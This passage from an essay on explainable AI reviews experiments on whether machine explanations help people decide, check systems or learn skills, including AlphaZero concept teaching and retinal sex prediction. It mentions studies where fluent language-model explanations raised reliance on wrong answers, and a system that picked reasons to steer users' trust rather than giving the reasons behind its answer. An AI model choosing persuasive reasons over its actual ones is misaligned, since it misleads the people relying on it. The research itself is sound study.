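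A rival proof announced within hours of Alpöge's illustrates the old arrangement. Alessandro Masullo, a former student of Conrad's, had written a draft of about 900 pages without AI. He can presumably explain it, but on 21 November other mathematicians were still working through it and could not yet say whether it was correct. Alpöge's proof was certainly correct by then, although nobody understood it.

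### Where there is no Lean

Lean can certify a theorem because people can write the whole statement in code, and its truth then depends only on the axioms. Some facts about neural networks can be proved the same way. A person could prove in Lean that Network A outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is on, and the compact proofs that Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour give similar guarantees for slightly larger networks. Programmers can also prove that a sorting program always puts a list in order, because "in order" has an exact definition.

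Whether a mole is malignant depends on the tissue, so it cannot be proved from axioms. No one can write code that defines which photographs show a malignant mole, and if someone could, the hospital would use that code instead of the network. Doctors have to rely on biopsies and trials, which have the same limits as any record of past tests. A decision to refuse a loan may never be checked, because the bank does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

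## Whether explanations help the people who ask

A doctor who cannot wait for a biopsy may have only the machine's answer and its explanation. Experiments can show whether the explanation helps her. In the cheapest ones, researchers ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation. Others measure how often people decide correctly with a machine's advice, and a few test whether people can learn to do what the machine does.

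### The feeling of understanding

People sometimes accept a reason that contains no information. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz describe an experiment with 120 people at a university copying machine in New York. An experimenter asked each person if she could use the machine first. She gave some people no reason, some a real reason (she was in a rush) and some an empty one (she had to make copies). A request counted as small if she had fewer pages to copy than the other person. The table shows how many people let her go first.

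| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

For small requests, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For large requests, it worked no better than giving no reason, so people seem to listen more carefully when agreeing is more of a burden. The evidence for the famous result is also weaker than its reputation suggests. For the small request, 9 of 15 people agreed when given no reason and 14 of 15 agreed when given the empty one. On a standard exact test, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. Valerie Folkes partly repeated the experiment in 1985 and found that people did take in what the reason said, since they agreed less often when the asker could have avoided the problem.

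There is better evidence that people misjudge how much they understand. Cadario and colleagues took their before-and-after ratings from *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. In its first experiment, 16 graduate students rated their understanding of devices such as zips and cylinder locks lower after trying to explain some of them. In further experiments, the drop was much smaller for facts, procedures and film plots. It was largest for devices with many visible parts, perhaps because people mistake seeing the parts for knowing how they work.

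An irrelevant detail can also make a bad explanation more satisfying. Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested this in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). One of their examples was the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A bad explanation restated this by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Another version added that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which still doesn't explain it. On average, the 81 participants without training in neuroscience found the bad explanations unsatisfying, but rated the versions that mentioned the brain slightly above the midpoint of the scale. So did 22 students on a neuroscience course, but 48 experts did not.

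This result has held up better than a related one about pictures. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found in 2015 that superfluous neuroscience still made explanations more appealing. But Robert Michael and colleagues (2013) repeated a well-known study in which a brain image had made an article more convincing, and found almost no effect across ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Fluent technical prose may sway people more than a technical picture does, although nobody in these studies was judging a machine.

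A person's satisfaction with an explanation is therefore poor evidence that they learned anything from it. Satisfaction can still matter for other reasons. For example, a patient who feels ignored may not come back.

### Advice that comes with reasons

Rudin recommends readable models partly because people can spot the models' mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some could see the formula and its weights, and others saw only its predictions.

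People who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting how it would value a new apartment, so they had understood it. But they were no better at following its valuations when those were good. The formula valued one apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, far too highly, and people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In a later experiment, the disadvantage largely disappeared when a message pointed out what was unusual.

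The experiment shows that someone can understand a model and still be worse at catching its errors. It doesn't refute Rudin, whose main examples involve experts who study a model at length before anyone uses it. The participants in the experiment were estimating a dozen prices for a small fee, unlike the doctors who found the asthma rule.

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues point out that in most of these studies, the machine was much more accurate than the people. Anything that makes people accept the machine's answers more often, even an empty reason, will then look helpful. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time and a person alone 60%. If the person accepts the machine's answer in half the cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right, they will score 75%. If they accept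 it in nine cases out of ten, they will score 87%. If the machine and the person are both right 80% of the time, accepting more of the machine's answers in this way won't improve the score.

Bansal and colleagues used machines about as accurate as their participants. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were favourable and answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. People with the machine's advice did better than people or the machine alone, but adding explanations did not improve results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

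Clinicians reacted in much the same way. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases with chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without help. Advice from a reasonably accurate program raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if the program also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer. The researchers also tested biased programs, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Advice from these programs lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without highlighting and 9.1 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The highlighting often fell on irrelevant parts of the X-ray, so the clinicians could have noticed that something was wrong, but mostly they did not.

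In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with a machine did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, though usually better than people alone. Explanations from the machine made no detectable difference. Because this average covers very different tasks and kinds of explanation, some explanations may still help. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper on AI advice in tutoring, describes earlier findings as mixed. It cites an experiment in which explanations of causes helped people recognise when the machine was wrong. In the same experiment, misleading pictures were often more persuasive than misleading text, and the two together could mislead people even more. When the picture and text disagreed, people were more likely to question the answer.

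### Fluent explanations from language models

A language model can explain any answer, including a wrong one. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), researchers showed 308 people answers to factual questions in different forms. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers if the model gave sources or if its explanation contradicted itself. The contradictions helped only because people noticed them, and a model that wrote better explanations would leave fewer to notice.

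In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to its answer. A brief, accurate statement of uncertainty may therefore be more useful than a longer explanation.

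Presenting the case against an answer as well as the case for it may keep people from trusting it too readily. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024) had 80 people check factual claims using either a language model's explanations or passages from a search engine. With explanations, people worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they followed the model too readily when it was wrong. Explaining both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this over-reliance, though people still did no better than with the search results.

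The effect may also depend on how much someone already trusts the system. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports experiments with lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. The system gave reasons for its answer when a person's trust seemed low, so that they would not dismiss good advice, and reasons against it when trust seemed high. This reduced mistaken reliance (following bad advice or ignoring good advice) by up to 38%. The approach raises a worry about honesty, because reasons chosen to influence the reader's behaviour, even for the reader's good, need not be the ones that produced the answer.

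### Explanations that people can check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations do help when checking them takes less effort than doing the task. In five experiments with 731 people, a machine suggested which exit a maze led to. Finding the way through a hard maze takes time, but checking a drawn path takes only a glance. When the machine drew its path, people followed fewer of its wrong suggestions. Explanations that took as much effort to check as the maze itself did not help. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that many earlier explanations had taken too much effort to check.

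*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2024) argues more generally that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an answer only if it lets them verify the answer. A drawn path through a maze does this, and a Lean proof does it perfectly. A list of the words that influenced a verdict on a book review usually doesn't, because the verdict can be wrong even if all those words did influence it.

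In *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis*, ophthalmologists looked for a fungal infection in microscope images of the cornea. They did better with a system that explained its answers than with one that didn't or with no system, and inexperienced readers were the most likely to benefit. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* reports gains in both speed and accuracy for early diabetic damage to the retina. Six ophthalmologists graded photographs without help, with a network's answer, and with the answer plus up to 12 boxes around the regions that had contributed most to it. Three of the six also co-wrote the paper, so the result needs repeating with outsiders. But in both tasks the system marked something small that a doctor knows how to recognise. The clinicians in Jabbour's study were shown a coloured region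 of a chest X-ray, which is harder to confirm or reject.

People also have to make the effort to check. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people choose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the machine's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These three groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received a suggestion with an explanation. They also liked the system less. The designs that prevented the most errors got the worst ratings, so a company that relied on customer ratings would have chosen a less effective design.

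Some researchers instead tailor the explanation to the reader. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong advice when only the parts of an explanation that matched their own reasons were highlighted. This may work because readers take the lack of a match as a warning. But they also stop seeing reasons they would not have thought of, which are the most important ones to know if the machine is relying on something like a hospital's metal markers.

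### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

The Go professionals who copied AlphaGo's openings wanted to play better themselves, and no experiment on advice can show whether an explanation would have helped them do that. Researchers would have to test what people can do after the machine is taken away.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters.

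They assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of numbers, v, with one number for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its number and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. AlphaZero considers many lines of play before it moves. The researchers compared the line it preferred with lines it rejected, and searched for a v that satisfied

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

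at every step, where z stands for the activations. Among the lists that did, they chose one with most of its numbers at or near zero. Such a list represents something that AlphaZero's preferred plan increases. They reversed the inequality to find things that its plans avoid.

To test whether each candidate concept could be taught, the researchers trained an early version of AlphaZero, one that seldom chose the same moves as the finished program, on positions that showed the concept. They kept the concept only if this version then did better on new positions of the same kind, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The early version also learned more from positions that showed a concept than from randomly chosen ones. Another test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, because patterns in grandmasters' games could account for them as well as patterns in AlphaZero's own games could.

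The grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and finally tried new puzzles. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
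| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from a quarter correct to nearly half. It rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster brought White's bishop straight out to a good central square. AlphaZero moved it further forward, so that Black would chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster, who called the idea clever, solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first but later solved two of the four new ones.

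Schut and colleagues say that the concepts are hard to put into words without oversimplifying them, and they describe this one only roughly, as improving one's own pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses. The grandmasters received a set of examples, as a chess coach might give, but no name or description for any concept. This suggests that an explanation of a skill need not be a statement, at least for people who already know enough to see what the examples have in common.

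It is less clear that the four grandmasters learned the particular concepts. The AI pupil's progress could be compared with training on random positions, but no second group of grandmasters studied random AlphaZero games, so the four may just have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think such experienced players already look for hidden ideas, and they call the study a proof of concept. The scoring may also have missed some learning. In a preprint of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final notes but chose a more familiar one.

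### A man's eye or a woman's

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network to estimate the risk of heart disease from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The network could also tell whether a photograph came from a man or a woman, which eye doctors cannot do. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it correctly told which was which 97% of the time.

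This case is cleaner than the puzzle about o3 and the beach because nobody could claim to recognise the cue. A good explanation ought to let a doctor see it. Poplin's team produced maps of the pixels that mattered. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* that these maps highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of a sample of photographs and the blood vessels in 71%. The maps show a doctor which parts of the eye to look at without identifying the cue.

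Some doctors doubted the result at first. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that nobody had yet replicated it. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) then reported a network that scored 0.93 on the same measure and classified 78.6% of photographs from another hospital correctly. The network did noticeably worse when disease had damaged the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp vision, which suggests some of the information lies there.

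Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues studied the eye instead of the network. They compared men and women on about 40 measurements that eye doctors already knew how to make. A formula that combined the useful measurements identified a person's sex correctly 77.9% of the time. Delavari and colleagues object that, with 40 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, we should expect about two false alarms even if men's and women's eyes were identical. They add that a network might use quite different features.

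Delavari and colleagues used their own network to suggest what to measure. They had far fewer photographs than Google, and their network scored only 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets. They mapped the important pixels and also altered photographs step by step until the network's prediction shifted toward male or female. The photographs shifted toward male gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels, and the edge of the optic disc grew sharper. The maps relied partly on guided backpropagation, which had done badly in Adebayo and colleagues' check, but Delavari and colleagues used the maps and altered photographs only as a source of guesses.

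They wrote down 14 guesses and tested them on 100 new photographs. Nine held up, and five of those held up again on another 400 photographs. Men's retinas had a greater total length of blood vessels, with more branches and more junctions. Vessels also covered more of the upper outer quarter of men's retinas, and the ring around the optic disc was darker. The guess that women have a larger area without vessels at the fovea held in the 100 photographs but not in the 400. Because nine of the 14 guesses failed, anyone who had simply described the maps to doctors would have taught them a good deal that was false.

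The differences between the sexes are small. The number of junctions distinguishes them best. If the measurements follow a bell curve, someone shown one man's eye and one woman's eye would be right about 58% of the time by guessing that the eye with more junctions is the man's.

Delavari and colleagues then taught the cues to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs. In a lesson of about 15 minutes, everyone saw a short presentation of the differences and practised on 50 pairs, with the right answer given after each. They judged 100 pairs without feedback before and after the lesson.

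| Share of pairs correct | Ophthalmologists | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 51.6% | 52.0% |
| During practice | 74.3% | 80.2% |
| After the lesson | 65.9% | 66.2% |

Both groups did about as well as guessing at first and clearly better by the end. The doctors' experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with sexing day-old chicks, where novices who learned one simple feature soon matched professionals. The difficulty in such tasks may lie in finding the cue rather than using it.

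People's final scores of about 66% are close to the researchers' own network's scores of 0.66 and 0.73, which also measure choices between one man's eye and one woman's. Delavari and colleagues take this as a sign that people had learned what the network had learned. But everyone received both the presentation and the practice, so people may have learned some or all of the skill from the 50 corrected examples rather than the explanation. A group that only practised would have settled this. The experiment also doesn't show that the network used the five cues. The cues do differ between men's and women's eyes, and the network's pictures suggested them, but nobody tested whether brightening the ring around the disc changed the network's answer.

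How Google's network predicts sex from retinal images remains mostly unexplained. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes the features behind such predictions as elusive, even with heat maps. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* extends the approach to eyes with diabetic damage, to learn whether the disease looks different in men and women. The value of the work lies in such uses, since doctors have easier ways to find out a patient's sex.

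### Which aim each experiment tests

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, propose judging an explanation by the understanding its audience gains. They distinguish functional understanding, which is enough to use a thing (knowing that a switch turns on the light), from structural understanding of how and why it works (being able to describe the circuit). The experiments mostly test what people can do, and the people who ask for explanations need to do different things.

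| What the experiment measures | Whose aim it tests |
|---|---|
| How satisfied or confident people feel | A seller who wants people to use the system |
| Whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice | A doctor deciding about one patient |
| Whether people can predict the system's answers | A buyer or auditor who wants to know how it will behave |
| Whether people can do the task without the system | A student, a Go professional or a scientist |

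Success on one row doesn't carry over to another. People who saw the apartment formula could predict its output well but caught fewer of its mistakes, and the ophthalmologists learned to sort photographs without learning how any network does it.

None of these experiments tests whether an explanation helps a refused loan applicant contest the decision. Researchers could test this by planting errors in applicants' files, giving applicants different explanations of the refusal, and counting how many find the error and get it corrected. A survey could miss the problem, because an explanation might leave people feeling fairly treated without helping them find the error.
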